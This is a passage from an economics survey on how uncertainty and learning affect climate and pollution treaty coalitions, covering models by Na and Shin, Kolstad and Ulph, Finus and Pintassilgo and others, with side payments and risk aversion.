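The two remaining countries may still cooperate if their stakes are similar. The country with the smaller stake stays only if its stake is at least 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of its partner's. Here the stakes are 0.35 and 0.45, a ratio of 78 percent, so both would stay. If the three countries' stakes had been 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the closest pair would have had a ratio of only 67 percent and no coalition would have formed. Na and Shin also found that, after learning, either two countries cooperate or none do, depending on how much the countries differ.

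| Three countries | Signatories | Total abatement | Total payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes unknown, no agreement | 0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Stakes unknown, stable agreement | 3 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Stakes known: 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| Stakes known: 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

Even when no country signs an agreement, the total payoff is slightly lower if countries know their own stakes. With stakes of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, they abate by 1 in total whether or not they know them, but knowing them lowers the total payoff from 0.83 to 0.81. The country with the largest stake then makes deep and expensive cuts, while the one with the smallest stake leaves cheap cuts undone. As Finus and Pintassilgo explain, all the countries have the same costs, so the cheapest way to reach any total is for each to abate by the same amount. Countries that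 don't know their own stakes do this without intending to.

### Joining first and learning later

Countries might also join an agreement under uncertainty and learn what they stand to gain or lose before they abate. This sequence is called partial learning. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, it usually led to a very small coalition when the uncertainty was shared. In Na and Shin's setting, however, Finus and Pintassilgo find that three countries still join, as they do without learning.

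If all three countries join, the news does not change what they do, because their stakes always add up to 1 and each abates by 1. The news would matter only if a country left. If that country had a large stake, the two remaining members would have small ones, so they would abate little when their abatement was most valuable to the leaver. In the example with stakes of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, a country that leaves before learning its stake expects a payoff of 0.48, compared with 0.50 if it stays. The grand coalition is now stable without relying on indifferent countries to join.

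For Na and Shin's three countries, learning is harmful when it comes before the decision to join. But this result depends on countries being unable to withdraw once they learn their stakes. If they could withdraw, the country with the stake of 0.20 would want to leave, just as it would not want to join if it knew its stake from the start.

### What the veil leaves undecided

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how people should choose when they don't know their own position, and the same question arises in this model. Suppose the three countries must choose in advance among an agreement of all three, an agreement between the two with the largest stakes, and no agreement. With stakes of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, they would eventually receive the following payoffs.

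| | Stake of 0.45 | Stake of 0.35 | Stake of 0.20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sign | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The two with the largest stakes sign | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| No agreement | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Someone who follows Harsanyi and compares average payoffs would choose the grand coalition, the agreement among all three countries. Someone who considers only the worst position, as the parties in Rawls's original position do, would choose the agreement between two, because its lowest payoff, 0.31, is higher. The comparison with Rawls is loose, since he was choosing principles for the basic institutions of a society. Na and Shin's countries choose the grand coalition because they care only about the expected payoff. Behind the veil, very cautious countries could also all prefer the same agreement, but it might be a smaller one.

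Learning harms this agreement only because the members cannot share out the gain, so payments between countries would remove the conflict. Na and Shin did not allow for payments, but Fujita shows that suitable ones can keep all three countries together even after they have learned their stakes. In the example, the country with the stake of 0.45 could pay 0.24 to the one with 0.20. The recipient would then have 0.34, the same as if it left, and the payer would keep 0.61, slightly more than the 0.60 it would get by leaving.

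### Why three is the limit

Na and Shin's grand coalition includes every country in their model, which makes the veil of uncertainty seem very powerful. Kolstad and Ulph object that this result is an artefact of having only three countries, because at most three countries will join a coalition in this kind of model.

The payoff formula shows why. Let there be n countries with unknown stakes, so that each acts on an average stake of 1/n, and let m of them sign. The gain to a signatory from leaving is

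(m − 1)(m − 3) / 2n².

With two signatories, the gain from leaving is negative, so both stay. With three it is zero, as in Na and Shin's case, and with four or more it is positive, so members leave. The total number of countries affects the size of the gain but not the number of signatories at which it becomes positive. In a world of four countries, each would get 0.50 from the grand coalition and 0.59 by leaving it.

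With twenty countries, three would sign and seventeen would stay out. The total payoff would be 1.245, compared with 0.975 without an agreement and 10 if all twenty signed. The agreement would achieve about 3 percent of the possible gain, whereas three signatories in a world of three countries would achieve all of it.

Fujita also finds that the grand coalition fails before learning whenever there are four or more countries, if the rest keep cooperating after one leaves. Side payments can't prevent this, since countries with the same prospects would all have to be paid to stay. Fujita therefore calls Na and Shin's result "questionable". This is too harsh if it refers to the direction of the result as well as its size. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with more than three countries, three sign before learning and only two afterwards, so learning still reduces membership when there are no payments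 between countries.

The objection does expose a gap in the original argument. Brennan and Buchanan's citizens choose a constitution that binds all of them, so no citizen can stay outside it and still enjoy the benefits. Once they agree on the terms, the problem is solved. States that agree on the terms of a treaty still have to decide whether to join, and the veil of uncertainty doesn't reduce the temptation to stay out and benefit from other states' efforts. It affects only disputes that arise because some states have more at stake than others.

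### Measuring the difficulty of agreement

A model with only two countries leaves out this choice between joining and watching others cooperate, so it is a poor guide to the size of treaties but useful for studying disputes over terms. In *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, Kolstad (2005) used such a model to make Young's claim about ease of agreement measurable. He measured the difficulty of agreement by how large a payment one country would have to make to the other before both preferred full cooperation to acting alone.

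Each country's stake is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two stakes are independent. Suppose first that both countries have the same costs as those in Na and Shin's model. Before learning their stakes, each expects to gain from cooperating, so no payment is necessary. If they then learn that their stakes are 0.4 and 0.8, full cooperation would leave the first country 0.16 worse off than if each acted alone and the second 0.56 better off, so the second would have to pay the first at least 0.16.

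With equal costs, one of the two countries needs such a payment in about seven cases out of ten. Averaged over all cases, the payment is 0.12, about a third of the two countries' combined gain from cooperating. Before learning, each country can weigh its possible losses against its possible gains, but a country that has learned it will lose no longer has a chance of gaining to offset the loss.

Known differences between countries make agreement harder even behind the veil. If one country can abate at less than half the other's cost, it needs a payment from the start, because it would do most of the abatement under a cooperative plan. In practice, governments always know some of the differences between them, even when future damage is uncertain.

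Kolstad acknowledges that the measure is imperfect, because countries could reach any agreement with a positive total gain if payments between them were easy. The size of the payment matters only because governments find it politically difficult to pay one another. He also excludes treaties whose obligations depend on what the countries later learn. Such a treaty could, for example, require more of whichever country proved to have the most at stake, and might remove the reason to negotiate before the facts are known.

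### Using doubt as cover

Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, applied another two-country model to acid rain, which is caused by sulphur drifting across borders from power stations and factories. Kolstad reads it as support for Young, because the two countries are alike and cooperate under uncertainty, but stop cooperating when full knowledge reveals large enough differences between them. In his 2005 paper, however, Kolstad complains that the analysis does not make clear how the veil helps cooperation.

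In his own summary, Helm emphasizes that countries can use the veil of uncertainty to hide their distributional interests. His model drops the common-prior assumption, which says that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the world probably works, and that their beliefs differ only because of what they have since learned. Helm finds this assumption especially doubtful for countries with different cultures and scientific traditions. If countries start from different beliefs, a government that would lose from a treaty can defend its position by appealing to whichever account of the science suits it, and other governments can't easily tell whether it is sincere.

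Helm used the model to illustrate the negotiations over the first Sulphur Protocol, signed in Helsinki in 1985, which required members to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent. Britain, whose emissions drifted towards Scandinavia, did not sign. Its government maintained that the scientific case for such cuts was incomplete. A later book by Helm, *Economic Theories of International Environmental Cooperation*, discusses the misuse of scientific uncertainty as a bargaining tool.

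This is nearly the reverse of Young's idea, in which the veil makes governments fair because they don't know their own interests. Helm's governments know roughly what their interests are and use the general uncertainty to disguise them.

In the model in *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation*, an ambitious agreement has to compensate states that would be in a weak position if cooperation broke down. When others can't tell which states are vulnerable, those that aren't have a reason to claim they are, either to receive compensation or to avoid paying it. This makes ambitious agreements harder to reach. Uncertainty about winners and losers may therefore help if governments don't know their own positions, but it can do harm if each government knows its own position and not the others'.

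### Cholera and the case for waiting

The best-known historical argument against Young comes from Cooper's study of treaties against disease. Twelve states met in Paris in 1851 to discuss common rules against epidemic disease, above all cholera, but they disagreed about how cholera spread. Quarantining ships would protect everyone if people carried the disease from port to port, but would disrupt trade without any benefit if it arose from local filth and bad air. Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in the early 1880s, but governments did not conclude a cholera convention with lasting effect until 1892, at the seventh of these conferences.

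Cooper bases his conclusion that uncertain benefits delay cooperation on such disagreements about what a measure would achieve. The history fits his explanation but can't prove it, because steamships and the Suez Canal also shortened the journey from infected ports to Europe during those forty years, which gave governments another reason to act. Self-interest also played a part in the scientific disagreements. Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet and would have borne much of the cost of quarantine, and British delegates were among those who doubted that it worked. Their doubts may have been genuine, but they also served British interests, as one would expect from Helm's argument.

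Political scientist Keisuke Iida's 1993 article on analytic uncertainty helps to compare Cooper's argument with Young's. Iida distinguished strategic uncertainty, about what kind of opponents a government faces, from analytic uncertainty, about how the world works. Governments under analytic uncertainty don't know what a policy would do for themselves or for anyone else. Iida used a simple example to argue that this uncertainty slows cooperation. Kolstad observes that Iida studied shared uncertainty and Young studied distributional uncertainty, and that they reached opposite conclusions.

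Neither of Iida's terms quite matches Young's veil, which requires governments to be unsure how they themselves would fare under an agreement. Under strategic uncertainty, a government is unsure about its opponents but can know its own interests perfectly well, as states do when they falsely claim to be vulnerable. Analytic uncertainty can include uncertainty about one's own interests, since a government that doesn't understand the climate or the economy may also be unable to predict its own gains. But it also includes doubt about whether the proposed remedy would do any good, which gives governments no reason to sign.

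The evidence on this last point is mixed, so Iida's conclusion does not always hold. Frankel and Rockett had warned that a wrong economic model can do harm. But Ghosh and Ghosh (1991), in *Does model uncertainty really preclude international policy coordination?*, used eleven models of the world economy and found that uncertainty about the effects of policies could give governments another reason to coordinate.

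Cooper and Young contradict each other if Cooper's claim covers every kind of uncertain benefit, but the reason he gives for it is narrower and is consistent with Young's argument. In the cholera negotiations, governments disagreed about whether quarantine worked, and some knew they would pay more for it than others would. They did not share the ignorance about winners and losers that Young's argument requires. The countries in Na and Shin's model, by contrast, agree on exactly how much total benefit a unit of abatement brings, and the only thing they don't know is who will receive it.

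Together, the two arguments suggest that governments will agree most easily after they have accepted that a remedy works and before they can tell who needs it most. There may be little time between those two points, or none. Research that shows how cholera spreads also shows which ports are most exposed to it, and a climate model good enough to convince a sceptical government may also be good enough to predict how that country's farmers will fare.

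## Many unlike states and side payments

In Na and Shin's model, three countries do worse if they learn their stakes before they negotiate. Later models include more countries and add uncertainty about the total damage, since governments are usually unsure about that as well as about who will suffer it. Some of these models also let the winners compensate the losers.

### When each state draws its own damage

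Kolstad and Ulph (2011), in *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements*, gave each state its own unit damage cost, γ. Each state draws a low or a high γ independently of the others, so all states have the same prospects at first and differ later. States still either pollute or abate fully. Dellink and Finus (2009), in *Uncertainty and Climate Treaties*, report that in this article and the earlier ones in the series, the total payoff is mostly highest with no learning, second highest with complete learning and lowest with partial learning. In a very few cases, it is highest with partial learning and lowest with complete learning.

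The earlier example of twenty states shows how such a ranking can arise. Suppose each state is equally likely to draw 0.11 or 0.55. If the states never learn their draws, they act on the average of 0.33, so four sign and the expected total payoff is −89.6, as it was when all twenty shared one value.

If states learn before joining, a coalition abates when its members' values of γ add up to at least 1. Mixed coalitions do not last, because abatement is worthwhile for a low-damage state only in a group of ten or more, and a mixed group of that size would keep abating if that state left. A stable coalition therefore consists of either two high-damage states or, if at least ten states have drawn the low value, ten low-damage states.

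Each kind of state prefers the agreement that the other kind signs. A low-damage state gets −1.1 as one of ten low-damage signatories but −0.98 if two high-damage states sign instead. A high-damage state gets −4.5 if ten low-damage states sign, but at most −8.9 if two high-damage states do.

If the states learn only after joining, two sign, and they abate only if both turn out to have high damage, which happens one time in four.

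| Twenty states, separate draws, p = 0.5 | Members | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | −112 |
| Partial learning | 2 | −109.0 |
| Complete learning, two high-damage states sign | 2 | −100.8 |
| No learning | 4 | −89.6 |
| Complete learning, ten low-damage states sign whenever there are ten | 2 or 10 | −77.6 |

Partial learning again gives the worst outcome. Complete learning can do better or worse than no learning, depending on which kind of state gives way, and the stability test doesn't determine which kind does.

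In his 2003 draft, Kolstad had already considered separate draws for states that learn after joining. He concluded that the outcomes are "exactly the same" as when all states share one value, because states decide whether to join by their expected payoffs, which he took to be equal in the two cases. In the example, his conclusion holds at p = 0.5, where two states sign either way, but not at p = 0.9, where low damage is much more likely. At p = 0.9, either two or ten states sign with a shared value, while the only stable coalition with separate draws has six.

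The number changes because whether a coalition abates depends on the mix of states in it. When all states have the same damage value and a member leaves a group of ten, there is a 90 percent chance that the other nine will stop abating. When each state's value is drawn separately, the nine keep abating if at least one of them has high damage, and the chance of that is 61 percent. Leaving is therefore less risky, and the group of ten breaks up. A group of six also abates if at least one member has high damage, but a group of five needs at least two. If one of the six left, the chance of any abatement would fall from 47 to 8 percent, so all six stay.

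Kolstad saw some tension between his result and Young's view. But he pointed out that Young's argument is mainly about committing before learning, and the states in Kolstad's draft have only one chance to commit.

### Which kind of uncertainty makes learning harmful

Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, used Na and Shin's payoff formula but allowed any number of states. They compared three kinds of uncertainty about the benefits of abatement. In the first, all states have the same stake but don't know how large it is. In the second, each state randomly receives a different stake from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so states know the total but not who has which stake. In the third, each state draws its stake independently from those numbers, so both the total and the distribution are uncertain. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) also considered states that don't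 know which of them will have the highest abatement costs.

The rankings depend on the number of states. For twenty states, they are as follows, by expected total payoff.

| What the states are unsure of | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| How large the common stake is | Complete and partial tie, then none | The same |
| Who has the larger stakes | None, partial, complete | Complete, none, partial |
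| Both | Partial, none, complete | Complete, partial, none |
| Who has the higher costs | Partial, complete, none | Complete and partial tie, then none |

When only the size of the common stake is uncertain, learning helps, which is the opposite of what Kolstad and Ulph found in 2008 for shared uncertainty. Three states sign whatever the stake is, so learning its value does not shrink the coalition, and it lets states match their abatement to the stake. If the stake is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, knowing it raises every state's expected payoff by 25 percent compared with acting on the average of 1. Kolstad and Ulph's result therefore depends on their linear payoffs.

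When only the distribution is uncertain, Na and Shin's conclusion holds for any number of states. If there are more than three states and they learn before joining, only the two with the largest stakes sign. If they learn after joining, three sign, but learning still does some harm when other states stay out, because the states then divide the cuts less evenly.

Uncertainty about costs works differently, because a state that knows its costs are low can take on more of the abatement. Learning after joining is therefore better than never learning. Without side payments, learning before joining still reduces membership. Only the two states with the highest costs sign, and they abate least, so with seven or fewer states learning before joining is the worst of the three cases.

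Governments negotiating over climate change are unsure about both the total benefit and its distribution, and Finus and Pintassilgo regard this combination as the most relevant. Without side payments, complete learning ranks last with up to 28 states. It ranks first only with 32 or more, when the few states that sign tend to have large stakes and so abate a great deal.

Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) say in the abstract of the published version of *The role of uncertainty and learning* that the conditions under which ignorance helps are "rather the exception than the rule". That is fair if the alternative to learning early is never learning, or if states can pay one another. It is too strong for a group of twenty states that can't make payments and could sign now and learn later, because this partial learning then gives a better result than either learning before signing or never learning.

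### Paying a state that has little to gain

Finus and Pintassilgo test whether payments can hold a coalition together by comparing its total payoff with the sum of what each member would get by leaving. If the total is at least as large, the coalition can give each member what it would get by leaving and share out any surplus. If the total is smaller, no payments among the members can hold the coalition together. Payments make no difference if the states don't yet know their stakes, because they all expect the same stakes and none has a reason to pay another.

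Suppose nine states learn that their stakes are 1 to 9, and those with stakes of 9, 3, 2 and 1 form an agreement. Each member abates by 15, the sum of the four members' stakes, at a cost of 112.5. The five outsiders together abate by 30, so total abatement is 90.

| Stake | Payoff inside, before payments | Payoff if it left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 697.5 | 472.5 | 225 |
| 3 | 157.5 | 202.5 | −45 |
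| 2 | 67.5 | 140 | −72.5 |
| 1 | −22.5 | 72.5 | −95 |

The state with a stake of 1 gets a benefit of 90 at a cost of 112.5, so it would leave without compensation. It stays if it receives 95, and the other two small members stay if they receive 45 and 72.5. The state with a stake of 9 can pay the three of them a total of 212.5 and still be 12.5 better off than if it left.

The payments work because the states have different stakes. On its own, the state with a stake of 9 would abate until its last unit cost 9, while the one with a stake of 1 would stop when its last unit cost 1. For the high-stake state, paying the other to abate is much cheaper than making deeper cuts at home. Nine identical states could not make such bargains, and only three of them would sign.

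Large coalitions need very unequal members, however. Let each member's share be its stake divided by the coalition's total stake. From the payoff formula, payments can hold m members together only if

sum of the squared shares ≥ (m − 2) / (2m − 3).

For three members the threshold is a third, which any three states meet. For four it is 0.4. The coalition in the example reaches 0.42, mostly because one member has 60 percent of the total stake. Of the 126 groups of four among the nine states, it is the only one that meets the threshold. With eight states, no group of four does. This fits Finus and Pintassilgo's finding that payments enlarge the agreement only when there are at least nine states. When they average over the stable coalitions, complete learning overtakes no learning only at ten states.

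The threshold of nine or ten may not hold in real negotiations, because the model's stakes run from 1 up to the number of states, so adding a state also widens the gap between the largest stake and the smallest. Differences between states also don't help cooperation very much in this model. With stakes of 1 to 20, side payments can sustain an agreement among at most five states. The best such agreement achieves about 6 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation, compared with 3 percent for an agreement among three states that don't know their stakes.

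### Twelve world regions

Payments achieve much more in a model based on climate data, in which abatement costs differ as well as benefits. Dellink and Finus divided the world into twelve regions and calculated the costs and benefits of abatement from 2011 to 2110. Each region decides once whether to join. They made 20,000 random draws of the uncertain benefits and costs, compared the three timings, and repeated this under five sets of assumptions about discount rates and regional damages. The stable agreements achieved the following shares of the possible gain from full cooperation, averaged over the five sets.

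| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.7% | 26.3% |
| Partial learning | 4.0% | 38.7% |
| Complete learning | 1.2% | 63.3% |

Without payments, learning before joining weakens the agreement, as Na and Shin would expect. Yet in all five sets of assumptions, the regions' total payoff is higher with either kind of learning than with none, because knowledge also helps regions that act alone. Under the main assumptions, the total payoff without an agreement is about $14.7 trillion if the regions learn the facts and $10.4 trillion if they don't. An agreement without payments adds $0.48 trillion under no learning, $0.77 trillion under partial learning and $0.44 trillion under complete learning. Compared with no learning, learning before joining therefore reduces the gain from the agreement by $0.04 trillion but raises the payoff without an agreement by $4.3 trillion.

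A policy-maker who cares more about emissions than total payoff would read the results differently. Without payments, carbon concentrations in 2110 are slightly lower under no learning, because regions that never learn the facts abate more on average. Only complete learning with payments gives lower concentrations than no learning in all five sets of assumptions.

Side payments turn unequal benefits from a handicap into an advantage. When Dellink and Finus doubled the spread of regional benefits, the total payoff under complete learning fell from 15.1 to 13.2 trillion dollars without payments. With payments, it rose from 30.8 to 38.2 trillion, and an agreement of all twelve regions was stable in 22 percent of the draws. Under the main assumptions, the coalition that was stable most often had nine members, including China, India and the European Union but not the United States, and it was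 stable in only 16 percent of the draws.

The amounts are not very reliable. Dellink and Finus warn that some of the inputs, especially the benefits of abatement, are "guesstimates". The ranking is more reliable because it held under all five sets of assumptions, though all five come from the same model.

### Where the damage falls

Meya, Kornek and Lessmann (2018), in *How empirical uncertainties influence the stability of climate coalitions*, tested another model, MICA, which has eleven regions. They based their ranges for damages and abatement costs on surveys of published estimates. They separately varied abatement costs, the overall level of damage, its distribution among regions, and how sharply damage rises with temperature. They ran the model about 500 times for each and checked whether any member of each of twelve chosen coalitions would want to leave.

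Coalition stability was most sensitive to the regional distribution of damage. All the coalitions that were stable without payments under the standard assumptions broke up in many of the runs that varied this distribution. Changing the overall level of damage made less difference because it did not alter the differences between regions.

The effect of unequal damage again depended on side payments. Without payments, coalitions whose members suffered more unequal damage were significantly less stable in eight of the eleven cases that allowed a comparison. In all twelve cases with payments, greater inequality was associated with a stronger incentive to stay in the coalition. A coalition of Africa, China, the European Union, India, Russia and the United States was never stable without payments. With payments, it was stable in some of the runs with varying regional damage, but not under the standard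 assumptions.

These results support Finus and Pintassilgo on the effect of differences between states, but they don't show whether states should negotiate before or after learning, because the regions in MICA always know their damages and costs when they decide. The random draws represent the researchers' uncertainty, not the governments'. The importance of regional damage also partly reflects the model's input ranges. To keep the spread in world damage the same, Meya and colleagues had to let each region's damage vary about two and a half times as much when regions varied separately as when they varied together.

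### Who would pay

In all these models, payments cost nothing to arrange, and every state knows what every other would get by leaving. Finus and Pintassilgo acknowledge that leaving out the costs of redistribution is optimistic. In the example of nine states, the payer gains 225 from the agreement and must give the others 212.5 of it to keep them in. If more than about 6 percent of what it paid were lost to administration or corruption, the agreement would fail.

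Side payments also require both sides to keep their promises, which the models assume they do. The payer has good reason to promise the money, since the others would leave the agreement without it, but less reason to pay once they have made their cuts. If it pays first, the recipients have less reason to make the cuts. Paying in instalments as the cuts take place would limit how much either side could lose.

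Knowing how much to pay is harder. The right amount depends on what a member would get if it left, which nobody can observe while it stays. Suppose the member with a stake of 2 convinces the others that its stake is 1. They would abate a little less and pay it more, and it would end up with 155.5. If it told the truth, it would get between 140 and 152.5, depending on how much of the surplus it received. Compensation therefore gives states a reason to understate their stakes, much as Helm's governments use scientific doubt to disguise their interests. Better public evidence about each state's stake would make payments easier to set, although the same evidence also makes them necessary.

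Voters and parliaments would have to accept the payments too. Kolstad notes that if poor countries gained most from a climate treaty while rich ones bore the costs, the poor would have to pay the rich, which he calls "obviously a political non-starter". Dellink and Finus's inputs show how easily this could happen. Under their main assumptions, the United States, Japan and the European Union receive 63 percent of the world's benefit from abatement. Under an alternative set, they receive 30 percent, while India and the regions grouped as the rest of the world receive 40 percent. The model treats a dollar from India like a dollar from Japan, so payments work well in it under both sets of assumptions.

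Finus and Pintassilgo suggest that states could make the payments indirectly, by trading emission permits. A state that received more permits than it needed could sell the surplus to the others. This might be easier to defend at home than a direct payment to a foreign government, but the states would still have to agree on who should get the extra permits.

If governments can arrange compensation, they have less reason to sign before the facts are known. If they can't, joining early and setting obligations later gives the best results in Dellink and Finus's model. The same is true with fewer than 32 states in Finus and Pintassilgo's model, where both total benefits and their distribution are uncertain. This advantage depends on members staying in after they learn that they have little to gain.

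## When governments are averse to risk

In the models described so far, states are risk-neutral, so a 1 percent chance of losing 100 is no worse than a certain loss of 1. Real governments may well fear the rare disaster more. Economists who add this fear to the models find it can reverse Kolstad and Ulph's ranking, so that states do better if they learn the truth before they negotiate.

Suppose a state can have either a sure income of 100 or a gamble that pays 150 or 50 with equal probability. Both are worth 100 on average, but a risk-averse state prefers the sure income. Economists describe such a state with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of income adds less utility than the one before. Falling from 100 to 50 then costs more utility than rising from 100 to 150 adds. Ulph and colleagues use the formula

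utility = π^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where π is income and ρ (rho) is the degree of relative risk aversion. If ρ is 0, utility is the same as income. If ρ is 1, the logarithm of income takes the place of the formula. A state with a ρ of 1 would give up the gamble for a sure income of 87, and one with a ρ of 5 would accept 59.

### Why a shared danger is hard to insure

Economists often treat governments as risk-neutral because a large country can spread many independent risks over its whole population. Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, argue that this reasoning does not apply to climate change, which would harm whole communities at once and could cost them a sizeable part of their economies.

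Insurance between countries has the same limit. Suppose each of twenty states has a 50 percent chance of losing 8. If the losses are independent and the states share them through a common fund, each loses about 4, with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 4. But if a single event determines whether all of them lose or none does, no unharmed state can compensate the others, and each still loses 8 or nothing. Side payments can therefore insure states against distributional uncertainty, but not against shared uncertainty about the size of the damage.

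### How caution changes conduct

States that cannot insure themselves can still reduce the risk by polluting less. Bramoullé and Treich (2007), in *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?*, studied risk-averse polluters without a treaty and found that they always emit less under uncertainty than under certainty, because each cuts back to limit its risk. Polluters that act alone emit too much for their common good, so these cuts benefit all of them and can leave them better off than if they had known the damage for certain.

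In an earlier draft, Bramoullé and Treich (2005) concluded that governments should generally not set up institutions for sharing risk before dealing with the pollution. A polluter with insurance would have less reason to cut back.

Risk aversion can also change the kind of problem that states face. In a prisoners' dilemma, each of two states pollutes whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither polluted. Endres and Ohl (2003) assumed that the two states dislike variable payoffs. As Ulph and colleagues describe the model, payoffs vary less when both states abate, so more risk-averse states find cooperation more attractive. Above one threshold of risk aversion, the dilemma becomes a game of chicken, in which each state would rather abate alone than have both pollute, but would prefer that the other abate instead. Above a higher threshold, it becomes an assurance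 game, in which each state is willing to abate if it expects the other to. The states then mainly need to coordinate, and a promise to abate is easier to believe.

Neither effect appears among non-signatories in Kolstad and Ulph's model, because a state acting alone is better off polluting whether damage is low or high, however risk-averse it is. Risk aversion can therefore affect the outcome only by changing what signatories do.

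### When abatement reduces risk and when it adds to it

Boucher and Bramoullé studied how risk aversion affects the size of an agreement when states never learn the truth before they act. They compared a version of the problem in which states cut pollution that does uncertain damage with one in which states pay for something that may benefit everyone, such as research on nuclear fusion. If states are risk neutral, both versions give the same coalition.

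The payoff formula shows why risk aversion separates them. Let a be 1 if a state abates and 0 if it pollutes, and let A be the number of states that abate. The payoff in the pollution model can then be written as

payoff = 1 − a + γA − γN.

The last term, γN, is the damage if nobody abates. This damage is uncertain because γ is, and each state that abates reduces it. The research version has no such term. States that contribute nothing run no risk, and those that contribute pay a known cost for an uncertain benefit. Abatement therefore reduces the variance of payoffs in the pollution version, while a contribution increases it in the research version.

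In the example of twenty states, risk-neutral states form a coalition of four in either version. Risk-averse signatories are more willing to cut pollution, so a smaller group is enough to make abatement worthwhile, and Boucher and Bramoullé's formulas give a stable coalition of two to four members. Risk-averse states are less willing to pay for research, so a larger group may be needed before they contribute fully. The stable coalition then has four to ten members.

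These results arise because every signatory must be pivotal. When states are more willing to act, some members become unnecessary and leave. In one of Boucher and Bramoullé's pollution simulations, with a hundred states, greater uncertainty reduced the coalition from ten members to nine.

According to Ulph and colleagues, Hong and Karp (2014) corrected the interpretation of this result. What matters is whether the action makes payoffs more or less variable, not whether the task is described as providing something good or preventing something bad. A treaty to fund an unproven technology for cleaning up pollution could thus behave like the research version, even though its purpose is to prevent harm.

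Boucher and Bramoullé conclude that reducing uncertainty about pollution can help both by making states less anxious and by encouraging more of them to join an agreement. But they compare wider and narrower ranges of possible damage with the same average. A government that learns the true damage may find it much worse than that average, and Kolstad and Ulph's model predicts a small coalition in that case.

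### Adding risk aversion to the three timings

Ulph and colleagues studied risk aversion under no learning, partial learning and complete learning. They assumed shared uncertainty. They also gave each state a fixed income in addition to its gains and losses from pollution, because the effect of a loss on utility depends on how rich the state is. They set this income at 1.1 times the most damage the state could suffer from pollution by all the other states.

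In the example of twenty states, where γ is equally likely to be 0.11 or 0.55, this rule gives a fixed income of about 11.5. If nobody abates, each state gets 10.3 if damage is low and 1.5 if it is high.

If three signatories that do not know the damage abate, each gets 9.63 or 2.15, an average of 5.89. If they pollute, the average is 5.90. Risk-neutral signatories therefore pollute, and they abate only if a fourth member joins. Even slightly risk-averse signatories accept the lower average because abatement raises their worst outcome from 1.5 to 2.15. Since three such members are willing to abate, a fourth can leave without ending the agreement.

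If ρ is 2, two signatories are enough, and the third leaves as well. Under complete learning, risk aversion does not affect membership, because nothing is uncertain when states decide whether to join. There are still ten signatories if damage is low and two if it is high.

The table below shows the guaranteed income each state would accept in exchange for its prospects, before it knows whether it will be a signatory or an outsider.

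| Twenty states, p = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories under no learning | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Value of no learning | 7.02 | 5.58 | 3.96 |
| Value of complete learning | 6.70 | 5.19 | 4.00 |
| Value of partial learning | 6.40 | 5.05 | 3.95 |

Risk aversion has two opposing effects here. When ρ rises from 0 to 1, the advantage of no learning over complete learning grows from 0.32 to 0.39. No learning still leads to one more signatory if damage is high, which is when a cautious state most wants help. When ρ reaches 2, both timings lead to two signatories if damage is high, but complete learning leads to ten if damage is low. Complete learning now does better overall, although it gives states no better protection against high damage.

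Risk aversion also affects the larger coalition that can survive under partial learning. In the example, ten states stay together only if the probability of low damage is at least 82 percent when ρ is 0, or 93 percent when ρ is 2. A state gains from leaving if damage proves high, and a risk-averse state values that gain more because high damage makes it poorer. Ulph and colleagues, however, found that risk aversion makes the larger coalition slightly easier to sustain in most of their cases.

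### Half a million simulations

Ulph and colleagues used their 500,000 random draws to count how often each timing gave the highest expected utility at different levels of risk aversion. To help interpret ρ, the second column of the table gives the sure income a state would accept instead of the gamble on 150 or 50.

| ρ | Sure income accepted | No learning best | Complete learning best | Partial learning best |
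|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 86.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 51.3% | 46.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 87 | 36.3% | 61.6% | 2.1% |
| 2.5 | 71 | 16.6% | 81.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 59 | 7.7% | 89.5% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 52 | 2.4% | 91.7% | 5.9% |

A state with a ρ of 20 is extremely cautious, since it would turn down an equal chance of 150 or 50 for a sure income of 52. The reversal doesn't depend on such high values, because complete learning already leads when ρ is 0.99. Ulph and colleagues note that empirical estimates of ρ range from 0 to 100, depending partly on whether researchers measure wealth, income or profits.

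At high values of ρ, the main cause is the one in the example. When ρ is 20, the coalition under no learning shrinks in 87 percent of cases to the size it would have if damage were known to be high. When ρ is 0.99, this happens in only 9 percent of cases, but in half of the cases signatories under no learning abate only partly. Unlike risk-neutral signatories, they may cut pollution just enough to limit their losses if damage is high. The remaining pollution lowers the value of the agreement.

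For a particular danger, the change can be abrupt. Ulph and colleagues worked through a case with twenty states and damage costs of 0.0615 or 0.1289. Complete learning was best when ρ was 0.5, no learning was best at 0.99 and 2.5, and complete learning was best again from 5 upwards. Under no learning, the ten signatories emitted 45 percent of the maximum when ρ was 0.5, but nothing when it was 0.99. A negotiator who knew that governments were moderately risk-averse would still not know which timing was better.

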